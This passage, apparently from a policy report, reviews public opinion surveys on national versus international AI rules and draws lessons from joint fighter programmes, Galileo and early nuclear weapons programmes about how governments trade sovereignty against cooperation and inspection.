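Neither the nationalist article nor the Hawking article had a detectable effect on either answer. Only the Musk article had an effect, reducing agreement with the call for military investment. GovAI's text gives the reduction as "27%" without specifying whether this means percentage points, a relative change or a movement along the answer scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number.

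The experiment does not show that nationalist messages about AI are harmless. Everyone in it, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the nationalist article may have added little. Respondents also saw no great conflict between competing and cooperating. On average they weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between the two answers was close to zero (−0.05).

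### Choosing between national and international rules

Later studies asked people what kind of AI rules they want, often through a conjoint experiment. Respondents see two imaginary proposals side by side, each a random combination of features, and choose one. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used pairs like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
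| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

A person might pick Proposal 1 for its purpose, its authors or its level (national or international), and one answer isn't enough to tell which. Across thousands of random combinations, the other features balance out, so if people choose international proposals more often than national ones, the level must be the reason.

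Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents chose proposals for safety about 56 per cent of the time and those for innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points.

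This small preference did not hold in every country. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments matter most for limiting frontier AI. Respondents favoured international rules most strongly for military AI, which is a little surprising because governments usually guard their independence most closely in defence.

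People's views on whether rules should be international do not seem very firm. The preference for international rules was almost 3 points stronger when a topic came last in the survey than when it came first. Respondents also chose the proposal on the left of the screen 56 per cent of the time, so position affected their choices about as much as a promise of safety did. Random placement keeps this habit from biasing the results, but the habit suggests that many respondents were not thinking very hard.

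Safety gave national and international proposals about the same advantage. People who want safer AI do not seem to insist that it come from an international body, so a government could satisfy much of this demand with domestic law.

One question in the survey asked whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Respondents who agreed had a stronger preference for international AI rules. Because everyone saw the same wording, the answers show that attitudes to sovereignty and to AI rules are correlated, but not that mentioning sovereignty changes people's views.

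"International level" also understates what a treaty might involve. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv described more demanding agreements to 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The proposals varied in subject, number of participating countries (40 to 160), who led the drafting, and whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.

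Respondents preferred agreements with many members and United Nations leadership, and they strongly supported some forms of enforcement. This is encouraging for safety agreements, since Gallego and colleagues had raised the possibility that some publics would resist enforcement as a loss of sovereignty. But a phrase such as "global enforcement" is abstract, and respondents could support it without picturing foreign officials in a data centre paid for with their taxes.

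A British poll suggests less support for international decision-making. Spiked's *Starmer is playing with fire with his Brexit betrayal* (2025), an article attacking the Labour government, reports that "UK governments alone" was the most popular answer on who should decide policy in all 20 areas surveyed. It fell short of a majority in only three: AI regulation, data protection and trade rules. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg's British respondents favoured international rules. People may favour such rules and still want their own government to have the final say. The poll and the conjoint differ in too many other ways to show that question wording caused the gap, but an experiment could easily test whether it did.

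### Who should run the most capable systems

Shared development also raises the question of who should operate frontier AI. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

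The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues see this as openness to cooperation, but stress that the same people cared a great deal about national leadership. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which reports on the same survey, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10.

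This does not quite show that people who value American dominance prefer multinational oversight. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so combining support for the two partnerships overstates support for sharing control with other countries.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated that, for each extra point of importance people gave to American leadership, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 18 per cent, and the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 26 per cent. People who valued leadership were more likely to choose any of the named options, with only a slight preference for their own government.

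Worry about China made a bigger difference. People who worried more also trusted the US government and private firms more, but did not trust multinational partnerships more. By Sargent and colleagues' estimates, a person who rates that worry at 10 has nearly two and a half times the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership as a similar person who rates it at 5. Pride in American technology may therefore be fairly compatible with sharing control, and fear of a rival less so. But this is only a correlation, and a general distrust of foreigners could produce both the worry and the choice.

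### Safety against falling behind

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters more directly about the trade-off with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In an earlier poll by the firm, in March 2025, a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

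These voters seem willing to give up some national advantage for safety, which counts against the idea that appeals to competition always outweigh safety concerns. But the rules were American, and a voter can accept strict laws made in Washington and still reject any role for foreign inspectors.

Concern about leadership is also less intense than the RAND figure suggests. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. Another 34 per cent of all respondents called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Much of the difference between the two surveys may come from their scales, since a person who gives a 6 out of 10 might well answer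 "somewhat important".

Distrust of the rival could be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the wish to lead. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, where respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least. This distrust might make people more supportive of verification, or more reluctant to admit the rival's inspectors.

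### European sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is popular in Europe. Woman Digital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports results from a February and March 2026 Eurobarometer survey, the European Union's regular opinion poll. It found that 82 per cent of respondents wanted the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign digital technology. When the question mentioned a slightly higher price, 58 per cent said they would switch to a European provider.

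These respondents support independence for the EU and its 27 member states together, so a French citizen who wants European control could consistently support a model built jointly with Germany and Italy. The same survey found that Europeans want regulated AI as well as digital sovereignty, as The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports, so they seem to consider the two compatible. However, regulation by the EU differs from regulation by a world body that includes China and the United States, and the poll provides no evidence on support for the latter.

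Events may explain some of this enthusiasm. Johan Linåker, a Swedish researcher quoted by Euronews (2026), links Danish interest in digital sovereignty to American threats against Greenland. People polled after such a threat are reacting to it as well as to politicians' language.

In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers ran experiments in Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden on how American demands to abandon digital regulation affect people's digital policy preferences. They argue that a sense of threat raises support for sovereignty, while fear of economic retaliation can reduce it. Another survey, in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden, asked whether people would support AI sovereignty even if it meant more expensive and worse products. Both projects treat sovereignty as a policy people might choose, so neither shows whether hearing about it makes people less willing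 to sign a safety agreement.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle that. Researchers would describe the same national AI programme to everyone, but present it to half of them as a matter of independence and to the other half as a matter of better public services. They would then ask each person separately about a joint programme with allies, a testing agreement and a cap on training checked by foreign inspectors. The answers would show whether the wording affects support for building together differently from support for accepting rules. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 6 percentage points, and about 4,400 for an effect of 3 points.

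### From answers to policy

Few people have thought about these issues before a pollster asks. Scott reports in *Almost Two Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* that only 11 per cent of French respondents had heard anything about their own country's plans to rely less on American technology companies. People without settled views are easier to influence, so an experiment could exaggerate a slogan's effect. It could also understate the effect, because a respondent reads the slogan once, while a government can repeat it for years.

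People can also say they want one thing but choose another when given concrete options. Gallego and colleagues' respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns about AI, yet favoured agreements on data protection. Most of the surveys also give respondents one side's case or none. In a real debate over a treaty, voters would hear from companies, generals, scientists and opposition parties, and the vaccine experiment suggests that hearing both sides weakens a nationalist message without cancelling it. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, based on a 2024 survey in the six countries Gallego and colleagues studied, found that arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and the private alternatives could affect support for regulation.

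Survey respondents do not negotiate treaties. Public opinion can limit leaders, particularly those who have made public promises about independence, but leaders often depart from it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that American respondents preferred safety to innovation, while their government emphasises innovation. In Avdagic and Sedelmeier's control group, 51.5 per cent wanted Britain to put COVAX first and 29 per cent preferred direct contracts. The British government supported COVAX but got most of its vaccines through direct contracts.

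## National and shared programmes in fighter aircraft and satellite navigation

Fighter aircraft and navigation satellites provide decades of evidence on how governments choose between building alone and building with partners. Ministers defended many of these programmes on grounds of independence, but disputes between companies over work and between air forces over what aircraft they wanted often explain the results just as well. None of the programmes involved a safety rule, so they are evidence only about shared development.

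### The square-root rule

A European fighter of the current generation cost roughly €12 billion to €15 billion to develop, about 25 to 30 per cent of the cost of the whole programme. The development cost is much the same whether air forces buy one hundred aircraft or a thousand, so countries that develop an aircraft together can share that cost. Production also gets cheaper with volume. Consultants working for Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the unit cost of defence equipment falls by up to 10 per cent each time output doubles (*Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation*, 2001).

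Partners also add costs, because more governments have to agree and more companies have to get some of the work. People in the arms business often estimate that if a national programme would cost C to develop, a joint one with n partners costs about C√n in total, so each pays about C/√n if they share the bill equally. Admiral Édouard Guillaud, then head of the French armed forces, explained this rule to members of parliament in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *La conduite des programmes d’armement en coopération* (2013). With two partners, the total is about 1.4 times the national cost and each saves about 30 per cent. With three, the total is about 1.7 times the national cost and each saves about 40 per cent.

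The best numbers in favour of the rule come from five programmes for which the National Audit Office could compare a joint and a national option:

| Programme | Partners | Joint development cost (national = 100) | Predicted by the rule | One equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 | 49 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 | 60 |
| Tornado strike aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 | 54 |
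| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 | 72 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 | 71 |

The costs fit the rule remarkably well, perhaps too well. They are officials' estimates from when Britain approved each programme, and nobody built the national versions. Officials who knew the rule may have had it in mind when making the estimates. Britain also left the frigate programme in 1999, and TRACER never reached production.

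Cooperation does not seem to have added much to the cost of Britain's joint programmes after they were approved. Their development had gone over budget by a net £1.3 billion, and the National Audit Office attributed only £145 million of that to cooperation, though it found that cooperation delayed programmes by 11 months on average. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that adding partners lengthens development, which counts against the common belief that problems begin when a third partner joins. But they measured time rather than cost, and said the data made even this simple hypothesis hard to test.

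Production savings are much less reliable. Governments usually insist that their own companies get work in proportion to what they pay, a principle known as *juste retour*. Partners then split jobs artificially and open several production lines for the same equipment. The auditor's consultants estimated that joint programmes achieve about half the economies of scale of national ones.

France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, found a similar pattern in *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018). It reported that France's partners paid more than €8 billion of the development costs of the A400M transport aircraft and the Tiger and NH90 helicopters, and that France could not have afforded to develop all its joint programmes alone. Yet four assembly lines produced only 185 Tigers, and the NH90 came in 22 versions. Cooperation worked better for a family of anti-aircraft missiles,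 for which France and Italy agreed on a common specification. A single integrated company built the missiles, and production cost about 10 per cent less than a smaller national run would have.

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a fighter costs €10 billion to develop and a country wants 250 of them at €100 million each. The country would pay €35 billion alone. With two partners that want the same number, its share of development falls to €5.8 billion. If unit costs fall by 5 per cent per doubling, half the normal rate, its aircraft cost about €23 billion. Its total bill is about €29 billion, a saving of 18 per cent. The saving disappears if the joint programme's final cost exceeds its estimate by about 21 per cent more than the national one's would have.

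### Whether joint fighters save money

An overrun of that size is quite possible. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a RAND study, compared American aircraft developed jointly by several military services with those developed by a single service. Nine years into full development, estimated acquisition costs had risen on average by 65 per cent for joint programmes and 24 per cent for single-service ones. Even in theory, sharing could not save enough to make up the difference. The F-35, which the American air force, navy and marines share, looked more expensive than three separate fighters under every plausible assumption.

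RAND's explanation is that the services have different needs, and an aircraft that meets them all becomes heavy and complicated. Lorell and colleagues at RAND recommend avoiding joint fighters unless the services' requirements are identical and stable.

This finding doesn't refute the square-root rule. The same treasury funds all the American services, so moving costs from the navy to the air force saves it nothing. But two countries splitting the cost equally on a joint programme that costs 30 per cent more than a national one each pay 65 per cent of the national price. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how much joint programmes waste than to how much a partner country pays.

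A government that insists on building at home pays a different premium. *Australia's Naval Shipbuilding Enterprise* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 2015), another RAND study, estimated that warships built in Australia cost 30 to 40 per cent more than similar ships built abroad. The Australian Defence Magazine's *Shipbuilding report from RAND released* gives a range of 20 to 45 per cent, depending on the type of ship, and notes that the government excluded submarines from the study.

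Birkler and colleagues thought that Australia could halve the premium it pays to build warships at home by starting a new ship every 18 months to two years, choosing mature designs and not changing them during construction. A good part of the premium therefore comes from stopping and restarting production, when yards lose skilled workers and have to train new ones. The benefits to the wider economy were unclear. Building at home also gives Australia less independence than it might seem to, since its newest destroyers at the time had a Spanish design and an American combat system.

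### France and the Rafale

In the early 1980s, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain discussed building a fighter together. France wanted a fairly light aircraft that could land on its carriers. It also wanted the aircraft to use a French engine, and Dassault Aviation, its main fighter manufacturer, to lead the design. The others preferred a heavier aircraft for air defence and would not accept French leadership. France left in 1985 and built the Rafale, while the other four built the Eurofighter Typhoon.

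French leaders had treated a national arms industry as a condition of independence since the 1960s. They held that belief both when France entered the talks and when it left, so it cannot fully explain why France left, but it did affect how much France was willing to concede. In the 2013 hearing, Guillaud described three circles of military equipment. France keeps the innermost one largely national, develops the next with Europeans and buys the third on the world market. He also said that fighters are so strongly associated with national industrial skill that joint arrangements become difficult or impossible. The Danes, by contrast, were equally happy to buy from Britain, France or the United States.

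Dassault's own preferences also mattered. In evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Future Aviation Capabilities* (2024), Trevor Taylor of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recalled relief in Britain when France left and said that Dassault had a reputation for recognising nobody as an equal. He also said that the company had never taken part in a joint aircraft programme. That is an overstatement, because Dassault developed the Alpha Jet trainer with Germany's Dornier in the 1970s.

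Under the square-root rule, France's departure raised the other partners' costs only slightly, which may help explain their relief. With five equal partners, each would have paid about 45 per cent of the cost of a national programme, and with four, each paid 50 per cent. France's share rose from 45 per cent to 100 per cent. On a fighter that costs €12 billion to €15 billion to develop, France would pay an extra €7 billion to €8 billion, less whatever it would have spent on adapting a joint aircraft for its carriers.

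It isn't clear that France paid more in the end. Lucia Retter of RAND Europe told the same committee that cost estimates for Eurofighter had risen from about £7 billion in 1985 to £37 billion in 2011, although the later figure also covers decades of support. French parliamentarians have claimed that a Eurofighter costs twice as much as a Rafale. 19FortyFive's *A New ‘Front’ Opens in the FCAS Fighter Fight* finds a smaller but still notable gap. France still lost the benefits of a longer production run. The Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* (2025) estimates that production would have been 10 to 20 per cent cheaper if Europe had bought one type instead of the Typhoon, the Rafale and Sweden's Gripen.

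France gained the freedom to sell the Rafale without asking its neighbours. Germany, a partner in the Typhoon, blocked further British sales of that aircraft to Saudi Arabia for several years, until January 2024. A partner's veto over exports is a loss of sovereignty that comes with shared development, and the square-root rule does not account for it.

### The Future Combat Air System

In July 2017, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to develop a new fighter, drones and a "combat cloud", a network linking aircraft and other forces. They were responding to Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, according to *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma* (Noll, 2026). Both leaders presented FCAS as a means to European independence. Appeals to sovereignty favoured a joint programme in this case because the aim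 was independence from the United States.

RUSI's *FCAS*, published shortly before the fighter project collapsed, describes it as primarily political, conceived when defence budgets were tight and Paris and Berlin needed to repair relations. The industrial terms received less thought. Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS, quoted by Tran (2026) in *From Fighter to Cloud*, blames the decision to divide responsibilities equally under French leadership without asking whether that could work. When Spain joined, equal division among the three countries gave Dassault, the supposed leader, a third of the work and Airbus, which represented both Germany and Spain, two thirds. Dassault demanded 51 per cent of the next phase. Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but refused to become a mere subcontractor.

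Müller and Issel report in *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* that Dassault and Airbus also disagreed about who would own their joint inventions, and that Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, was reluctant to share sensitive data and patents with Airbus. A company that already knows how to build a fighter has good reason to be careful, because its partner may become its competitor.

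France and Germany did not want the same aircraft either. France needed one that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons for its independent deterrent, while Germany needed neither capability. Airbus's proposal in early 2026 to build two versions made relations worse, and it would also have removed much of the saving from a joint programme.

Germany withdrew from the joint fighter in June 2026. Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) reports that Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, mainly blamed tensions between the companies and said that both governments would have liked to continue, but that "our hands were tied". He had an interest in blaming industry. Germany could have accepted Dassault's terms, and France could have pressed a company that depends heavily on French orders, but neither government cared enough about the joint fighter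 to do so.

The official case for European autonomy hardly changed between 2017 and 2026, except that Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American support strengthened it. Money and political influence changed a great deal. RUSI points out that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had a far larger defence budget than his predecessors, and that his coalition gave considerable weight to Bavaria, home to most of Germany's military aircraft industry. Macron was weak at home and had little influence over Dassault. These changes explain the timing better than arguments about sovereignty do.

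Requirements and independence overlap as explanations, though. France wants carrier aircraft and its own nuclear weapons because it wants to be able to act without allies. A long-standing commitment to national independence can therefore end a joint programme through the technical requirements it creates, even if no minister mentions sovereignty.

The drones and the combat cloud survived. Merz proposed making the cloud the centre of Franco-German defence cooperation, and Aviation Week reported that both parts would go into the next phase of development. Neither required the two companies to settle who would lead the design of a fighter. Before the split, however, RUSI had doubted that joint work on drones, avionics and software could survive it in any detail, since all of them have to fit the aircraft that use them.

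The end of the joint fighter also leaves France and Germany less independent than they had planned. France can design a fighter but may not be able to pay for one. Trappier put the cost at less than €50 billion, compared with estimates of €80 billion to €100 billion for the whole of FCAS, but he had an interest in a low figure. Germany has the money but has not developed a fighter on its own since 1945. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) warns that if Europeans fail to produce an alternative to the American F-35, they will have to rely on the United States, possibly well into the 2040s.

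Britain, Italy and Japan have so far kept together a rival project, the Global Combat Air Programme. Taylor considered its prospects better than those of earlier joint fighters because the three countries have comparable skills. In his experience, the hardest partner to work with is one that pays for a share of the work to catch up. Retter advised partners to agree at the outset which parts of sovereignty they cannot give up and which are only desirable. The programme has yet to produce an aircraft, and Britain has had trouble funding it.

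### The F-35 and operational sovereignty

The United States leads the F-35 programme and makes the main decisions, so its partners have less to quarrel about. Bellais (2023) argues in *The future of cooperative programs in Europe, paradox of a hybrid market* that European joint programmes lack a first among equals, whereas other countries accept Washington's specifications and division of the work because the United States is predominant. In return for accepting a junior role, they get a sophisticated aircraft from a very long production run.

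Britain paid half the cost of the definition phase of TRACER, a joint vehicle programme with the United States, in order to have an equal say. Its share would have been about a fifth if it had been proportional to the number of vehicles each country wanted, which was 316 for Britain and 1,000 to 1,500 for the United States. On the F-35, Britain paid about 10 per cent of the cost of an early phase, which the National Audit Office considered enough for only limited influence.

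By 2006, Britain had committed about $2 billion to developing the F-35 and was the most senior foreign partner, but the United States would not release the software source code. Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told a Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate and upgrade it independently. He called this "operational sovereignty". It resembles operational independence in AI, since Britain wanted to control its own use of the aircraft but was not asking to be able to build it without American help.

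In May 2006, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair said that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its F-35 aircraft with operational sovereignty. Britain joined the production phase that December. In 2009, American officials confirmed that no partner would get the source code. Instead, Britain shares a laboratory in Florida with Australia, where staff prepare the data files that the aircraft uses to recognise threats.

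Drayson made his threat explicitly and in public, but Britain still bought the aircraft. The private assurances may have been better than the public record suggests. Britain also needed a fighter for its new carriers and had few alternatives. Even so, the threat may have helped Britain get the declaration of May 2006.

The issue came back in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Canada ordered a review of its planned purchase of 88 F-35s, and Portugal's defence minister expressed doubts about buying the aircraft. Some European politicians feared that it contained a hidden "kill switch". The Pentagon denied this, but the United States would hardly need one, because a fleet cut off from American spare parts and software updates would become steadily less useful.

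Most F-35 buyers were not worried enough to leave the programme. Chatham House notes that Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy more F-35s, this time a version that can carry American nuclear weapons, and that Germany was reportedly considering buying more as FCAS stalled. Governments that already operate an aircraft have trained their pilots and built their bases around it, which makes leaving so expensive that their decision to stay is a poor test of how much they value independence.

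### Europe's decision to build Galileo

The American government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and provides its civilian signal for free. Until May 2000, the government deliberately made that signal less accurate than the military one. European governments had little financial reason to build a second system, but they worried that their aircraft, ships and telephone networks would depend on a foreign military.

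American officials objected to Galileo, Europe's planned alternative to GPS. In December 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that it could interfere with NATO's use of GPS. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europeans would become vassals, first in science and technology and then in industry. The EU's transport ministers approved the programme in March 2002.

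The desire for independence explains Galileo better than it explains the fighter programmes, because GPS was already available for free. But governments also expected a large market for satellite navigation equipment, and they competed for the contracts. Germany and Italy obtained the main control centres, and Spain obtained a ground facility after objecting to the 2007 funding settlement. The EU later divided the work into six packages and let no company lead more than two.

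The first plans for Galileo put the cost of development and deployment at a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying for much of the deployment. The companies and governments could not agree on who would bear the risks, and in 2007 the EU decided to pay for the system from its own budget. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, about eight years later than planned. By 2020, the EU had committed more than €10 billion to satellite navigation, including a smaller system that improves GPS signals. A single European country would probably not have paid that much when it could use GPS for free.

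Galileo also shows that a government can build an independent system and still accept limits on it. In June 2004, less than three years after Chirac's warning, the EU and the United States agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. As a concession, the EU changed its signal plan so that American forces could jam Galileo's open signals in a war zone without disrupting their own military signal. In return, receivers could use both systems together, which made each more useful.

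### Britain's satellite plan

Galileo has an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for armed forces, police and other government users. When Britain decided to leave the EU, it lost its right to take part in the secure side of the programme. EU rules let outside countries negotiate access to the signal but kept them out of the most sensitive development work. As a member, Britain had helped to write those rules and, according to its government, had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo.

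Theresa May, the prime minister, announced in late 2018 that Britain would not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure and would explore building its own system. She argued that the armed forces could not depend on a system Britain could not be sure of. The government had already set aside £92 million for design work, and it estimated the full cost at £3 billion to £5 billion.

Industrial interests, like the security argument, favoured a national system. A company in Guildford had built the navigation equipment for most of the Galileo satellites. Exclusion threatened this kind of work, and a national system would have given the engineers other work. The threat to build one may also have been a bargaining position, since Britain was negotiating its departure from the EU at the time.

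The government cancelled the plan in September 2020 and began looking for cheaper ways to provide navigation and timing services. It had spoken of independence as firmly as France did over the Rafale, but it had no existing national system and no partner to share the cost. It also had a tolerable alternative, because British forces could already use the encrypted military signal of GPS. The programme would have given them a backup at a cost of billions. Britain continued to rely on a system controlled by the United States, although it had left Galileo's secure service over a lack of control.

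## Independent nuclear weapons programmes and international inspection

Like governments buying fighter aircraft, governments that wanted nuclear weapons had to decide whether to rely on allies. They also had to decide whether to let outsiders check their work. Many described both decisions as matters of independence, but governments that built alone did not always refuse international control.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspectors, because its members can detect such tests from a distance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire one and accepts safeguards, the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays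 in civilian use. The NPT does not require the five to accept safeguards, so Britain and France could join both treaties without admitting inspectors. Their membership is therefore weak evidence that they would have accepted inspection of their weapons programmes.

### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. The plan was based on a report whose technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not stop a country determined to cheat. An international authority would therefore control the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

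Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft convention that would ban the bomb outright. States would destroy their stocks within three months and punish violators under their own laws. He called sovereignty a cornerstone of the United Nations. In March 1947, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. The following year, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the proposed authority as "a sort of international trust" run by American monopolies.

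Stalin's papers make the sovereignty argument look less important. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then suggested special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and Stalin agreed. Soviet leaders could evidently accept inspectors as compatible with sovereignty when it helped them in the debate. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

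Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider any one of several causes enough to explain the failure. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and the American administration had itself lost hope by mid-1946.

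The plan was also extremely demanding. It would have put foreigners in charge of mines and factories in a closed, centrally planned economy, and stopped Soviet scientists from learning what the Americans already knew. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Moscow would have responded to a milder offer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan, though at least one group has revived its idea of international control.

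The first Soviet test, in 1949, ended the American monopoly but did not make the Soviet government much more willing to accept inspectors. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, it offered two or three inspections a year on its territory, while the Americans wanted at least seven, and the two sides settled for a treaty without inspections. Soviet leaders first agreed to regular inspections of their missile bases in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, in a treaty that gave both sides the same inspection rights.

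### Britain

British scientists worked on the American bomb during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt privately promised Churchill that the collaboration would continue afterwards. In August 1946 the McMahon Act barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. That October Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told a cabinet committee that Britain must have its own bomb with a "bloody Union Jack" on it. One official recalled that Bevin was smarting from the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. A small group of ministers formally decided to build the bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested its first one in 1952.

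Ministers were motivated by security as well as pride. NATO did not yet exist, and they could not be sure that American forces would defend Europe again. The loss of access clearly mattered too, both as an insult and as a practical problem.

Britain's independent weapons programme eventually led the United States to resume nuclear cooperation. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and in 1958 the two governments began exchanging weapon designs. Britain then gave up its own long-range missile and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt, for its bombers. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in late 1962.

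At Nassau that December, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead. Britain would assign the submarines to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain could fire the missiles without American consent but needed the United States to replace them.

Britain signed the test ban in August 1963, as one of its three original signatories, and the NPT in 1968. Both treaties let a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", a phrase very close to the one used at Nassau. Like the exit clauses discussed earlier for AI agreements, these provisions let a government promise cooperation while keeping the final decision for itself.

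Neither treaty constrained Britain much. It already had a hydrogen bomb, it could test underground in Nevada, and the NPT recognised its arsenal. Britain volunteered some civilian plants for IAEA inspection, under an agreement that took effect in 1978, but kept the right to withdraw material for national security reasons. The offer was partly meant to reassure countries such as West Germany, which feared that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

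### France

French leaders spoke of nuclear independence more grandly than anyone in London. President Charles de Gaulle declared that the French force pointed *tous azimuts*, in all directions, which implied that an ally might one day become an enemy. But the programme was older than his presidency. Jacques Hymans (2021), in *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls a politician who described hiding money for it from parliament in early 1955 by putting it in the navy's budget. Since the programme was secret, public promises of independence can hardly have forced the government to start it.

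After the Nassau agreement, the United States offered France Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's. De Gaulle refused in January 1963. He pointed out that France had neither the submarines nor the warheads to use the missiles, which made the offer much less useful to France than to Britain.

France also refused the test ban. It had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb, in the atmosphere, until August 1968. Signing in 1963 would have delayed its hydrogen bomb, whereas Britain had already developed one. The stage each programme had reached explains the two countries' different choices at least as well as de Gaulle's language does.

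France's refusal to join the NPT is harder to explain in this way. Under the treaty, the French arsenal would have been recognised and exempt from inspection. France stayed out anyway, and told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave exactly as if it had joined. If talk of independence ever changed a decision by itself, it may well have done so here, though it affected France's formal commitments more than its conduct.

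France finally joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. The Cold War was over, inspectors had just uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, and China had joined a few months earlier. France held its last nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996 and ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998, by which time it had the test data it wanted.

France accepted some international inspection before it joined the NPT in 1992. European inspectors had long had access to its civilian plants, under rules that exempted material for defence, and the IAEA gained access to some of those plants in 1981.

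### India

India refused to join the NPT mainly because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to build them. In 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser who soon became foreign minister, described the global arrangement as "nuclear apartheid".

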